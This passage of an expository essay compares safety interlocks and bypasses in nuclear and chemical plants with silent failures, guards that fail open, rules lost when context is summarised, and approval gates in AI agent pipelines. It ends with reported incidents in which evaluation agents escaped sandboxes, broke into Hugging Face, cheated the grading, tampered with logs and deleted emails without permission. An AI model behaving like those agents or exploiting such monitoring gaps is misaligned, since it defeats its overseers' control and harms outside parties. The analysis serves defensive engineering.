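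The two cases are harder to separate in practice. Martinez-Guridi and colleagues give the timing of 11 power losses that followed a reactor trip or the start of emergency cooling. Eight came within about a minute. The other three came after 2 minutes 45 seconds, 5 minutes and 15 minutes. In the NRC's description of Issue 17, operators reset the signal from about two minutes onwards. Two of these three losses were at boiling-water reactors, which have different controls. The third was at Byron, a Westinghouse plant, 15 minutes after a trip, which was late enough for a crew to have pressed reset in a real accident.

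Suppose that 1% of pipe breaks led to a loss of outside power, and that a tenth of those losses came after the reset. The 0.002% would become 0.1%, and the final figure would be 50 times as high, or once in 10 million years. The NRC was probably right to drop the issue, even if its estimate was too low.

A related concern reached the NRC in 2006 and became its *Issue 201*. About four hours into a small leak, a plant may have to reuse the water that has collected at the bottom of the containment. Low-pressure pumps then feed high-pressure ones. If outside power failed at this point, the automatic sequence might start the high-pressure pumps first, with too little water at their inlets. The NRC multiplied the yearly frequency of needing this arrangement at a plant chosen as a bad case (4.1 × 10⁻⁴) by the chance of a random power loss within 24 hours (9.8 × 10⁻⁵). The result was 4 × 10⁻⁸ a year,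 and the NRC dropped this issue too, in 2007. Treating the power loss as random is more reasonable here, since the disturbance from the reactor's shutdown should have passed hours earlier.

### Choices for the procedure writer

The 1983 guideline begins with 14 steps for immediate action, in two columns. The left column gives the result that an automatic action should have produced, and the right column gives the response if it did not. For instance, if the injection pumps are not running, the operator starts them. Operators check the pumps and valves as well as the signal, so they can catch an action that started but failed partway.

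An isolation needs more care, since the automatic action may have been wrong. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire based its *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (1984) on the Westinghouse guideline. High flow to one steam generator automatically closes that generator's emergency feedwater valves, because a broken pipe is the likely cause. Seabrook's operators have to verify that the generator is faulty. If it isn't, they check that the feedwater line is intact before they restore the flow. In 1985, operators at Davis-Besse had to recover from a false isolation of both steam generators.

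A warning belongs before the step it concerns, because operators working down the page may act before they reach a note below it. When a step occurs in more than one place, procedure writers can easily overlook one. In the 1983 guideline, the right-hand column of step 19 contains a second reset, for a crew that has lost cooling water to a main coolant pump. Westinghouse printed the cautions there as well as before step 33.

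The writer also has to say which functions the step removes and when they return. Westinghouse's 1983 cautions cover restarting equipment after a power loss and switching the high-pressure pumps from one water tank to another when the first runs low. The cautions at the two resets don't mention the general block on automatic restart that came first in the 1982 guideline. The step may affect other functions too. According to the NRC's *Issue 110*, an emergency signal bypasses most of the machines' own protective trips, and a careful writer would check whether resetting the signal restores them.

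"May be required" is understandable in a guideline for plants with different wiring, but Seabrook kept the phrase in its own procedure, where the writers could have been specific. Neither caution says who should act. A clearer version for an invented plant might read:

*After this step, safety injection will not start by itself, even if pressure falls. This lasts until someone presses the injection button or closes the reactor trip breakers. If outside power fails, the operator at the reactor panel starts injection pumps A and B and reports the flow to the supervisor.*

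Even when a caution is good, operators read it at the reset but may need it half an hour later. Seabrook therefore repeated its main cautions on a summary page that the crew had to review periodically, so the two copies of each caution have to agree. One caution tells the crew to restart the low-pressure pumps by hand if reactor pressure falls too far. In the public scan of the procedure, the limit looks like 200 pounds per square inch on the summary page and 270 at the step itself, although the difference may be due to the poor print.

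The last choice is what state to leave equipment in when the crew no longer needs it. At Seabrook, operators who shut down a diesel generator must also reset it for automatic start. This step matters at any plant where stopping a generator can leave it locked out, as happened at Oyster Creek.

### When to defeat an interlock

Sometimes the right instruction is to prevent an automatic action. The emergency procedures for General Electric's boiling-water reactors contain several such instructions, mainly for an accident in which the control rods fail to go in and the reactor keeps producing power.

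In that accident, the operators lower the water level in the reactor to reduce its power. The protection system treats a low level as a sign of a leak, so it closes the main steam valves. This would cut off the condenser that is removing the heat and send the steam into a pool of water inside the containment, which can absorb only a limited amount of heat. The procedures therefore allow the operators to bypass the low-level signal and keep the valves open, but only if the condenser is working and nothing suggests a broken steam pipe or badly damaged fuel.

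The operators also inhibit a system that automatically lowers the reactor's pressure when the water level stays low. After a leak, this system lets low-pressure pumps refill the reactor, but if the rods are still out, a rush of cold water could sharply increase the power.

In both cases the interlock treats a low level as a sign of a leak, and the operators know this inference is wrong because they lowered the level themselves. That is a much stronger reason for a bypass than a suspicion that an instrument is wrong. Bypassing only the low-level signal leaves the valves' other closing signals in force, so they can still close if a pipe really breaks.

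Defeating an interlock may mean turning a key or connecting a jumper wire between two terminals in a cabinet. If the crew has to find the right drawing first, they may not be able to complete the step in time. The procedure should specify the terminals, where the wire is kept, the reading to watch while the protection is off, and the condition for removing the wire.

### Managing bypasses in process plants

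Chemical plants bypass protective functions, usually for maintenance or to keep production going, far more often than nuclear plants defeat them in an emergency. *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* (2019), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes an alumina plant that exploded in 1999. The plant used steam pressure to move a hot slurry through its vessels, and the slurry solidified if it stopped moving. To keep it moving, the staff had put the pressure control on manual and bypassed the interlock that would have stopped the process at high pressure. They had also disabled several leaking relief valves. When part of the electrical supply failed, the steam stayed on, the pressure rose and a vessel burst. The explosion injured 29 people.

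The three bypassed protections all guarded against high pressure, and the staff had the same motive for weakening each one, to keep production going. Someone reviewing each bypass separately might still have accepted it because other protections remained.

The institute recommends a temporary "management of change", a formal review before the bypass and a plan for ending it. Staff should tag the equipment, log the bypass, inform everyone affected and put other safeguards in place meanwhile. For an invented vessel whose pressure transmitter needs replacing, a log entry might look like this:

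| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Function removed | Automatic steam shut-off at high pressure, vessel 3 |
| Replacement | An operator watches a separate gauge and closes the steam valve by hand above the limit |
| Conditions | All relief valves in service; no other bypass on vessel 3 |
| Authorised by | Shift manager, after an engineer's review |
| Expires | 18:00 today; an extension needs a new review |
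| Restored by | Name, time and result of a test |

The "conditions" line would have prevented the combination at the alumina plant. The expiry time matters because the risk grows with the length of the bypass. If real demands on the interlock come at random, once a year on average, the chance of one during an eight-hour bypass is about 0.09%. If everybody forgets the bypass for six months, the chance is about 39%. Even a short bypass may be riskier than this if the reason for the bypass also makes a demand more likely. At the alumina plant, staff bypassed the interlock to run at higher pressure.

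### What writing a procedure reveals

To write a verification step, the writer has to list the automatic action, its correct result and a way to produce that result by hand. Often no one has listed these three things together before. If the writer can't find a way to do it by hand, or two drawings show different correct results, an engineer needs to address the problem before the writer adds a caution to the procedure.

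The NRC's *Bulletin 80-06* (1980) describes a hidden interaction of this kind in the reset itself. In November 1979, the owner of the North Anna plant reported that pressing the reset buttons after a safety injection had moved some ventilation dampers out of their emergency position. The training manual describes a reset that moves nothing, which is how the circuit should work. The owner then found similar faults in the circuits that respond to very high containment pressure. Resetting that signal would have let air bypass the filters in one area. If operators pressed the button within about three minutes, some of the pumps that spray water to cool the containment would not start, because their timers were still running.

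A procedure writer who knew only the intended behaviour could easily have placed the reset too early. A one-minute delay like the one on safety injection would have been too short for a three-minute timer. Surry and Beaver Valley, which shared an engineering firm with North Anna, had similar designs. The NRC told every operating plant to check its detailed circuit drawings, because it had found that the simpler logic diagrams might not match the installed wiring, and then to test whether all the equipment stayed in its emergency position after a reset.

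A walk-through can reveal such problems with less effort. One operator reads each step aloud and points to the control, while a colleague with the circuit drawings tracks which automatic signals are present. After each step, they ask what would happen if the power failed at that moment. Asking this just after the safety injection reset would reveal the hazard of Issue 17 within minutes. For steps outside the control room, they need to go to the equipment with the right keys and a stopwatch. Such a visit would very likely have revealed the problem of the locked rooms at Davis-Besse.

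A simulator adds alarms, time pressure and surprise. An instructor can cut the outside power at different times after the reset, without telling the crew, and measure how long the injection flow stays at zero. The simulator can also show operators a system that rarely runs, such as the isolation condenser that nobody on the Unit 1 shift at Fukushima Daiichi had seen working. But if its programmers worked from the logic diagrams, it repeats any mistakes in them. At North Anna, the simulated dampers would have stayed in place, and a crew could have rehearsed a faulty procedure without discovering the fault.

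### Does a caution shift the fault onto the operator?

A caution in a procedure leaves the fault in the system, so operators must remember it and compensate, possibly during an emergency. Changing the design removes that reliance on memory. The plants in the Oak Ridge survey chose design changes more than twice as often as procedure changes.

Research on human reliability gives this objection some support. A handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983 estimates the chance that a control-room crew has misunderstood an abnormal event at about 10% after ten minutes, 1% after 20 and 0.1% after 30. These figures rest largely on expert judgement. A crew that has read a caution should do better than one that has not, but it is hard to say by how much. The 10% error rate in Issue 17 was also an assumption. The NRC gave the operators no credit for reconnecting the pumps afterwards,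 although it thought they would probably understand the situation fairly quickly.

Davis-Besse is evidence both for and against relying on operators, because an operator's mistake cut off the feedwater and the crew then restored it by hand. Operators will make some errors, but they will also recover from some failures in ways that no designer planned.

The strongest argument for the reset is that operators must be able to stop the pumps for reasons no circuit can detect. That justifies having the button, but not leaving the pumps off after a power loss. According to the NRC, some plants' designs connected the right loads and others connected none, with a range in between, so better logic was apparently possible. The agency based its cost estimate on retraining because it was the cheapest solution, and even that looked too expensive for the risk.

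For those existing plants, the caution was a reasonable response to a very rare event. In a new plant, the logic could record that safety injection had occurred and reconnect the pumps after a blackout. It would have to distinguish a pump that an operator had stopped on purpose from one that had lost power, or it would undo the operator's decision.

Whether the restart should be automatic depends as much on the time available as on the cost. If the reactor can safely go without injection for an hour, a trained crew with a clear caution will very probably restore it. If the limit is only ten minutes, the handbook's figures suggest that about one crew in ten would still not understand the problem, so the restart should be automatic.

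## How AI agent pipelines lose fallbacks and monitoring

AI agent pipelines often run without a human operator who could step in, as a control-room crew can restart a pump that automation has left off if they notice in time. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the code of 40 popular open-source agent systems. They found that 48% of the outputs these systems request from a language model can decide what the program does next or can run as code, and that 73% of those outputs never reach a person.

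### The parts of a pipeline

A language model takes in text and produces text. A program called the *harness* turns it into an agent. The harness sends the model a task, some rules and a list of tools, which are functions for actions such as reading a file or sending an email. When the model's reply requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until a reply requests no tool. The text the model receives in one call is its *context*. The model has no other record of the task unless the harness has saved one elsewhere.

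A *guard* is a software check that can block, alter or flag what the agent does. Some guards are fixed rules, and others are language models. Many pipelines also have a gateway, which forwards each request to a provider (a company that runs models) and switches to a backup if that provider fails. Logs record what happened, and alerts notify a person about some of it, often through the same chat app the agent uses.

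At least four automatic actions in such a pipeline can disable something else:

| Automatic action | Reason for it | What it can disable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrying after an error | Most errors pass quickly | The provider's recovery, if every agent retries at once |
| Switching to a backup model | The first provider is down | The backup itself, if it has a limited allowance |
| Summarising the context | The context has a maximum length | A rule that the user gave earlier |
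| Filtering alerts | People ignore alerts that come too often | The alert for a real outage |

A guard can check only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (2026) lists 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, and eight designs for where to put the checks. A guard in a gateway in front of the harness receives tool requests in full detail. But the harness can also start tool servers as its own subprocesses, and the agent's code can open network connections directly, so some actions never cross the gateway. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a harness takes rules from the user, the project and the organisation, and its layers of checks can disagree, so the order in which they run is part of the rules.

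### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records in unusual detail how one pipeline failed over eight weeks. The pipeline is Wei Wu's personal assistant, which runs on a single Mac. It connects language models from eight providers to OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and sends messages over WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs handle tasks such as collecting notes and writing digests. The code has 4,286 unit tests, and a daily audit runs 827 more checks.

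Wu fully analysed the causes of 22 incidents from 9 April to 2 June 2026 in which a failure reached the live system and all the automated indicators looked healthy for a time. Wu puts these silent periods at 13 hours to 60 days. People caught about 70% of the failures by noticing that something seemed off in the assistant's output, such as a digest that looked shallow or had not arrived.

In one of the incidents, a component ran in an unfiltered fallback mode for five days without anyone knowing. It needed a registry file and looked for it in three places, but the deployment process had put the file in a fourth. The component logged the change, but nobody read the log entry. A companion feature that should have recorded health scores never ran. The unit tests passed throughout because their test folders used the same wrong file layout as the component.

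In another incident, the agent muted itself:

1. After handling an alert, the agent wrote "task complete" notes to a file it had named HEARTBEAT.md.
2. OpenClaw reserves that name. If the file has anything in it, the runtime tells the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement whenever nothing needs attention.
3. The gateway deletes that acknowledgement from outgoing messages, presumably to spare the user routine check-ins.
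4. For 13 hours, the model answered every message from the user with the acknowledgement, and the gateway deleted it.

The user received nothing, although each component worked as its designers intended. To remedy this, Wu intercepted any attempt by the agent to write to a reserved file and saved a harmless placeholder instead.

The gateway later went down completely for nine hours. (This is below the 13-hour low end of Wu's range, so the range evidently doesn't cover every incident.) Three alarms should have reported the outage. A quiet-hours filter suppressed both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. A program that checked whether the gateway was running logged a warning but alerted nobody. A restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Wu now requires alerts about the gateway to travel by a route that the gateway can't take down. An out-of-band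 network serves the same purpose.

For months, the daily audit recorded passes for 67 checks without running their code. The audit program read each check's code from one named field in a settings file, but these checks had it in a field with a different name. The program found nothing in the expected field, ran an empty piece of code, met no error and recorded a pass. Because of an earlier bug, the audit's summary counted checks that failed but not checks that crashed, so it could report that everything was in order when some checks had crashed.

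The longest silent failure lasted 60 days and affected backups to an external disk. The operating system denied scheduled jobs access to the disk. Wu went through six wrong explanations, partly because the operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools. They returned empty output, which was recorded as normal during the diagnosis. The tools now record denied access separately from an empty result.

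### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu divides the causes of each incident into three layers. The *trigger* is the outside event that starts it, the *amplifier* is the design flaw that spreads it, and the *concealer* is whatever keeps people from noticing it. In the HEARTBEAT.md incident, the trigger was the agent's choice of file name, the amplifier was a general-purpose file tool that could write to a control file, and the concealer was the gateway's deletion rule.

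The trigger and the amplifier resemble the initiating event and the propagation in the NRC's definition. The concealer is a useful addition because it usually needs its own repair. Telling the agent to avoid one file name would address only the trigger, and another can always arise. Amplifiers and concealers are limited in number, and operators can change them. According to Wu, every failure that recurred had been repaired only at the trigger.

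Wu also finds that how long a failure goes unnoticed depends on how far the fault is from anything that observes it, not on how complicated the code is. The 60-day failure, for example, was a missing permission. The finding is plausible, but 22 incidents of very different kinds are too few to measure this relationship.

### Sabotage tests and the audit's record

A sabotage test exposed the 67 empty checks, which had been adding 67 passes to every daily report. Wu requires a sabotage test for every new check, and one new check kept passing even though the fault was present. This led to the discovery of the mismatched field names. Other sabotage tests exposed checks that searched the code for a certain phrase and found it in their own text.

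Wu also found that the audit, as it stood beforehand, could not have fully caught any of the first 15 incidents, though it might have given a partial warning in two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of checking for that kind of fault. Wu added new checks after each incident, and in 13 of the 15 cases these would block at least half of future failures of the same class. Wu concludes that an audit prevents old failures from returning but does not predict new ones.

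The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the list contains only failures that got past the automated checks, so it could not include an incident that the audit had prevented. The 13 is an estimate of what the new checks would catch, not a count of failures they have stopped. In a separate exercise, Wu tried 16 ways of breaking the system, ten of them copied from known incidents. The defences missed some at first, but caught all 16 after Wu added checks for the ones they had missed.

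The study covers only one system on one operating system. Wu and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Claude also helped build the system and write the incident analyses, and it drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu discloses all this and has published the incident reports and the code. The 70% could reflect an unusually attentive owner, and the data excludes failures nobody has noticed yet, so the length of the longest silence is unknown. The individual incidents are therefore better evidence than the percentages, because a reader can follow each mechanism and check whether another pipeline has it.

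### When an error becomes a plausible report

In four of the 22 incidents, the assistant delivered false content that looked like normal output. Wu calls this *fail-plausible*. It goes beyond gray failure because the user also receives output that seems to come from a healthy system.

One case began with a malformed character in text collected from the web:

1. The character interrupted the program that was packing the text into a request, so the request was cut short.
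2. The model's server rejected it with an error message.
3. A logging function wrote the error message to the program's ordinary output. The next program treated that output as notes worth analysing and stored it.
4. A nightly job asked a language model to find themes in the stored notes.
5. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models.) The assistant sent it to the user as a routine digest.

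The most important repair was an addition of three characters that sent log messages to a separate channel, away from the data.

In another case, a monitoring alert stayed in the chat history as if the assistant had written it, so when the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the system alert and told the user to change a security setting on the Mac. In a third case, a digest reported a software release that had not happened, because the harness had added a list of relevant research papers to the context without identifying its source.

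The remaining case involved a language model only indirectly. A weekly review was written by a model, with a simple text filter as the fallback if the model call failed. The filter output leftover headings as the review, and the status file always recorded the model as the writer. The results looked plausible for weeks. Conventional software can therefore also hide a failure behind plausible output, but a language model can do so with almost any error message and produce more readable text.

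The assistant's best monitor was the person reading its output. A missing digest or a page of error codes would have alerted that person, but a well-written analysis probably would not. Wu's defences mostly keep errors out of the context. Log messages travel separately, the harness removes alerts from the conversation before the model receives it, and outside text is labelled with its source. The last layer is instructing the model not to invent facts.

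### Switching and retrying between models

Switching to a backup model can leave no backup for later jobs. In Wu's system, the gateway stopped sending requests to its main model after repeated errors. The daytime jobs moved to a backup provider and used up its free allowance, so the evening digest failed two days in a row. The alert contained only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because three programs had passed the error along and each had dropped part of the explanation.

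Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, describe five failures in gateways that serve several providers. They call a failure "loud" if ordinary monitoring would detect it and "silent" if every request still appears to succeed. Two of the five are silent. One of these occurred during a switch to a backup model:

1. The gateway kept the histories of all conversations in one shared store, so that it could send the right history to the backup.
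2. Several conversations updated the store at the same time.
3. The backup received pieces of other people's conversations and answered on that basis.
4. Every request returned HTTP 200, the code for success.

Almost all conversations continued correctly after a switch when five ran at once, but only about 28% did when 100 ran at once, so a small failover drill would have passed. Pandey and Singh noticed the fault because they were testing whether the answers still fitted the conversation. They found it in their own test set-up, so the 28% figure is weak evidence of how commercial gateways behave.

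The other silent failure merged separate tool requests into one broken request, which caused an error only at the next turn of the conversation. The three loud ones all involve an automatic action that made things worse:

- After a brief fault at a provider, 100 agents retried at the same fixed interval. Each wave of retries hit the provider's limit, and a quarter of the requests failed for good. Random, growing delays between retries prevent this.
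- A gateway counted the requests in progress and refused new ones above a limit. If the provider failed, the gateway didn't subtract the failed request. After enough failures it refused every new request although none was in progress, much like a generator left in lockout.
- A health check ran a database query in a way that made all other work wait. Since such checks run every few seconds, the check itself kept interrupting the service.

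Pandey and Singh conclude that silent failures are the most severe, but they base this on two cases. Their catalogue has only five entries, three from the bug tracker of a single project, LiteLLM, and two from their own stress tests. Wu's list excludes loud failures by definition. We therefore can't estimate from either source what share of failures is silent. In both, silent failures come to light when someone checks the content of the answers, not just whether a request succeeded.

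### Rules lost when the harness summarises the context

When an agent's context nears its maximum length, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction that one of them, OpenAI's Codex CLI, gives to the model that writes the summary. Under this instruction, the summary should include progress so far, key decisions, the remaining steps and any important "constraints, or user preferences". Whether a rule in the replaced text survives depends on how the model follows the instruction. If the summary omits the rule, the agent has no indication that anything is missing.

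Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the effect on seven models. Each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A long series of harmless tasks followed, and then a request that would break the rule. A program inspected the agent's final tool request to see whether it did. There were nine rules and three runs of each, which gives 189 sessions for each condition:

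| Condition | Sessions that broke the rule |
| --- | --- |
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule given, full context kept | 0% |
| Rule given, context summarised | 30% |
| Rule given, context summarised, rule added back word for word | 0% |

Chen then sorted the summaries by whether they kept the rule, adding sessions that contained hostile text meant to get it removed. The agents never broke the rule in the 90 sessions where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 sessions where the summary dropped it. That is close to the 47% for agents that never had a rule, so an agent that loses the rule seems to behave roughly as if it had never been given one.

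The choice of summariser affected rule-breaking more than the choice of agent. In one experiment, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries written by DeepSeek's model. An operator who tests an agent and later switches the summarising model may therefore lose a protection without changing the agent.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, which models often follow without being told. A safety test that covers only general norms could easily miss the problem. There was no loss for rules in the system message, a block of instructions that the harness left intact, but there was for rules in ordinary user messages, stored memory or tool results.

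Chen kept the summaries very short. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as the word limit fell from 300 to 15, so a harness that allows longer summaries should have fewer violations. In tests of two existing frameworks, with 20 sessions each, DeepSeek's model broke the rule in 65% of sessions with a LangGraph summarising step and in 100% with an AutoGen component that keeps only the latest messages. Chen also suggests that a summarised rule can be worse than none, because DeepSeek's model broke rules in 59% of sessions after summarising and in 37% without any rule. Each group had 27 sessions, so the difference is between 16 sessions and 10, which could well be chance.

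In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more lifelike test. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. When the context passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the harness summarised it, and a scripted message such as "continue" followed. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards.

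The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the other 75 (37%), close to Chen's 38%, though the tasks differ and the match may be a coincidence. It also deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived, for a total of 30. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One likely reason is that a summary can redescribe the task as deleting emails, which competes with the instruction.

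Wang and colleagues also inserted instructions into several kinds of long conversations and tested different ways of shortening the conversations. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. Two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary kept almost none, which lowered the average. One commercial model kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the material. In real programming sessions, no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 instructions already there. Calling an instruction important, repeating it, and shortening the context earlier all helped, but none was reliable.

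Both studies propose keeping rules outside the summary. Chen's harness adds the rules back word for word after each summary, which takes about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues use a small model that reads only the user's messages and maintains a list of instructions. This method kept over 90% of the instructions and raised compliance in multiple-choice tests to between 93% and 96%. But an agent can still break rules that are in its context. When Chen inserted a fake operator message that cancelled the rules, agents broke a protected rule in 17% of sessions. For an action that can't be undone, such as deleting email, it is safer to have a guard outside the context that blocks the action unless the user confirms it.

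### Guards that fail open

A guard can fail too, by crashing, timing out or returning a reply the program can't interpret. The guard *fails open* if the action then goes ahead, and *fails closed* if the program blocks it. Failing open is convenient because a fault in the guard doesn't stop the work, but the protection can disappear without any visible effect.

STORM, a program that writes research articles, has a guard of this kind. It asks a language model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests an answer that begins with "Yes" or "No". The code rejects the topic if the reply starts with "No" or if the call fails. It approves the topic after any other reply, including "no" in lower case or a refusal to answer, so the guard fails open when the reply is unexpected. A test that only disconnected the model would miss this problem, because the guard fails closed when it can't reach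 the model.

Weng and colleagues found this when they compared the checks such code needs with the checks it has. They examined 496 places where a program calls a language model. For each one, an AI agent without access to the code worked out the necessary checks from a description of the task, and another agent listed the checks in the code. Human reviewers examined the results. The code had some check before and after the call in 82% of the places, but met every requirement in only 5.3%. Overall, it failed to fully meet 63% of the requirements.

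Some failures come from how guards combine. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, an optional policy check can end in six ways, and according to Weng and colleagues, five of them allow the action. When the check allows an action, later guards that would fail closed never run. Someone reviewing only those later guards could reasonably conclude that the agent was well protected.

The 63% includes requirements that the code met partly or in the wrong place, and most of the shortfalls are probably harmless. Of about 1,700 shortfalls, the team found 114 that could lead to an unauthorised action or other real harm. These amounted to 60 distinct faults. The team triggered 38 of them in running software, and a small code change stopped all 38.

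In Wu's assistant, guards that failed open hid the same mistake in eight scripts. An automated tool had added a validation step to each script but left out a line the step needed, so the step crashed in all eight. An error handler caught each crash and skipped the validation. The jobs still ran normally, and all the tests passed. If the guards had failed closed, stopping the job when validation crashed, the mistake would have been noticed on the first run.

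A guard that fails closed blocks all actions when it breaks, including those that would make things safer. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, deals with this by separating emergency actions from the rest of the mission. If the guard finds an expired mission, out-of-date information or an error in its own rules, the robot may not continue its mission, but it may still take a few pre-approved emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force or asking a person for help. The design also forbids the robot from carrying out the model's commands directly when the guard has crashed. This approach is easier for a robot, which can often stop safely, than for an agent halfway through moving money between two accounts.

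### Approvals that pause only one action

In many pipelines, the last fallback is a person who must approve risky actions. A language model can request several tool calls in one reply, and the harness may run them in parallel to save time. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested what happens when one of those calls needs approval. In all five implementations that ask for approval before an action, the approval request paused only its own branch. Another action from the same step went ahead while the person was still deciding, so a rejection came too late to stop that action.

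Khan first tested the frameworks with small programs that involved no language model, so the fault lies in the frameworks rather than a model's choices. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval ran during the pause, while none of the 694 actions in later steps did. A reviewer who tests an approval by itself, or with actions only in later steps, will therefore find that it works.

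Stopping a run can fail in a similar way. If the harness cancels a task or reaches a time limit while a tool is working, the person may receive confirmation that the run has stopped before the tool sends its email or changes its database. On LangGraph, an action taken before an approval in the same step can also happen twice, because the framework restarts the step when the run resumes.

With live models choosing the actions, an action went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In ten tasks that Khan wrote to make it possible, GPT-4o, now an old model, requested an action that needed approval alongside harmless lookups in 14% of runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not occur. A newer model that makes more requests in parallel could trigger it without any change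 to the approval step.

Khan proposes a separate gate that holds every action until the person has decided. The gate blocked all the failures in the tests, but it works only if every action passes through it. A harness that can start subprocesses or open its own network connections may let some actions bypass it.

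## Incidents with AI agents

An AI agent may act outside a gate meant to contain it because of a hidden interaction, a misconfiguration, or disobedience. In a misconfiguration, a setting or permission differs from what the people in charge believe it to be. In disobedience, the agent acts against its instructions or beyond limits that its task plainly set. Disobedience is often only part of the cause, or not a cause at all. The best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026 mix these causes, and it takes some care to tell which mattered most.

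### The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

ExploitGym is an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In July 2026 OpenAI was running it on two models, one of them an internal research model that it never meant to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. In this incident and in another at OpenAI in September, agents got out through a supporting service that the sandbox could reach. The July agents went on to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

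| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic brings down an internal server; responders find that agents had taken control of it |
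| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two and stops the evaluation |

OpenAI learned of the break-in nine days after it began. Separate activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert on 19 July. Without that activity, OpenAI could have taken longer to find out.

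Several safeguards might have acted sooner. OpenAI had deliberately left off the classifiers that block hacking in its products because they would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work and had never covered the work in this incident. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the monitoring did not cover every training and inference workload that used tools. So no automatic action disabled either safeguard.

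The alert of 27 June worked, but people let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this kind of response among OpenAI's main failures. People probably let the run continue because an evaluation of hacking skills seemed to explain the alert. The alarm-suppression rule for the two cooling pumps had the same weakness, because it let a known cause hide a second one.

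OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also ran auto-review, a second model that checks risky tool calls, on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI tested the monitoring for another model by replaying situations in which that model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. These replays are useful, but the testers already know what the monitor has to find. An earlier page would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the run, and nobody stopped it in June.

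Part of this could still be called a hidden interaction, because the agents got out through an internal server that OpenAI had set up so that sandboxes would not need to contact public websites. But the agents found the route by searching for it, as a saboteur would, rather than by coincidence. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. An agent with an impossible task and plenty of time will keep trying things, so an estimate that treats finding a gap as a rare coincidence will be far too low.

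METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside check on OpenAI's account. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, partly by tampering with logs. OpenAI also found attempts to tamper with logs, including one method that misused automatic context summarisation, but it found none that had changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.

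### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, a Claude model got into real systems belonging to a total of three organisations.

1. Anthropic and Irregular, a company that supplied the test environments, misunderstood each other about the network. The machines had internet access, and neither company knew.
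2. From April, Claude models ran exercises there in which they had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that there was no internet access.
3. On 23 July Anthropic began its review, found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day.
4. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July, and it notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two that it could reach had noticed nothing.

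The earliest incident went undetected for 12 to 16 weeks. The expected safeguard, network isolation, did not exist. As at OpenAI, the safeguards used in the commercial product were off. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Occasional spot checks probably would not have, because a random sample of 1,000 transcripts has only about a 4% chance of including any of the six bad runs among 141,006. Trying to open an outside website from an affected machine would have exposed the fault on the first attempt.

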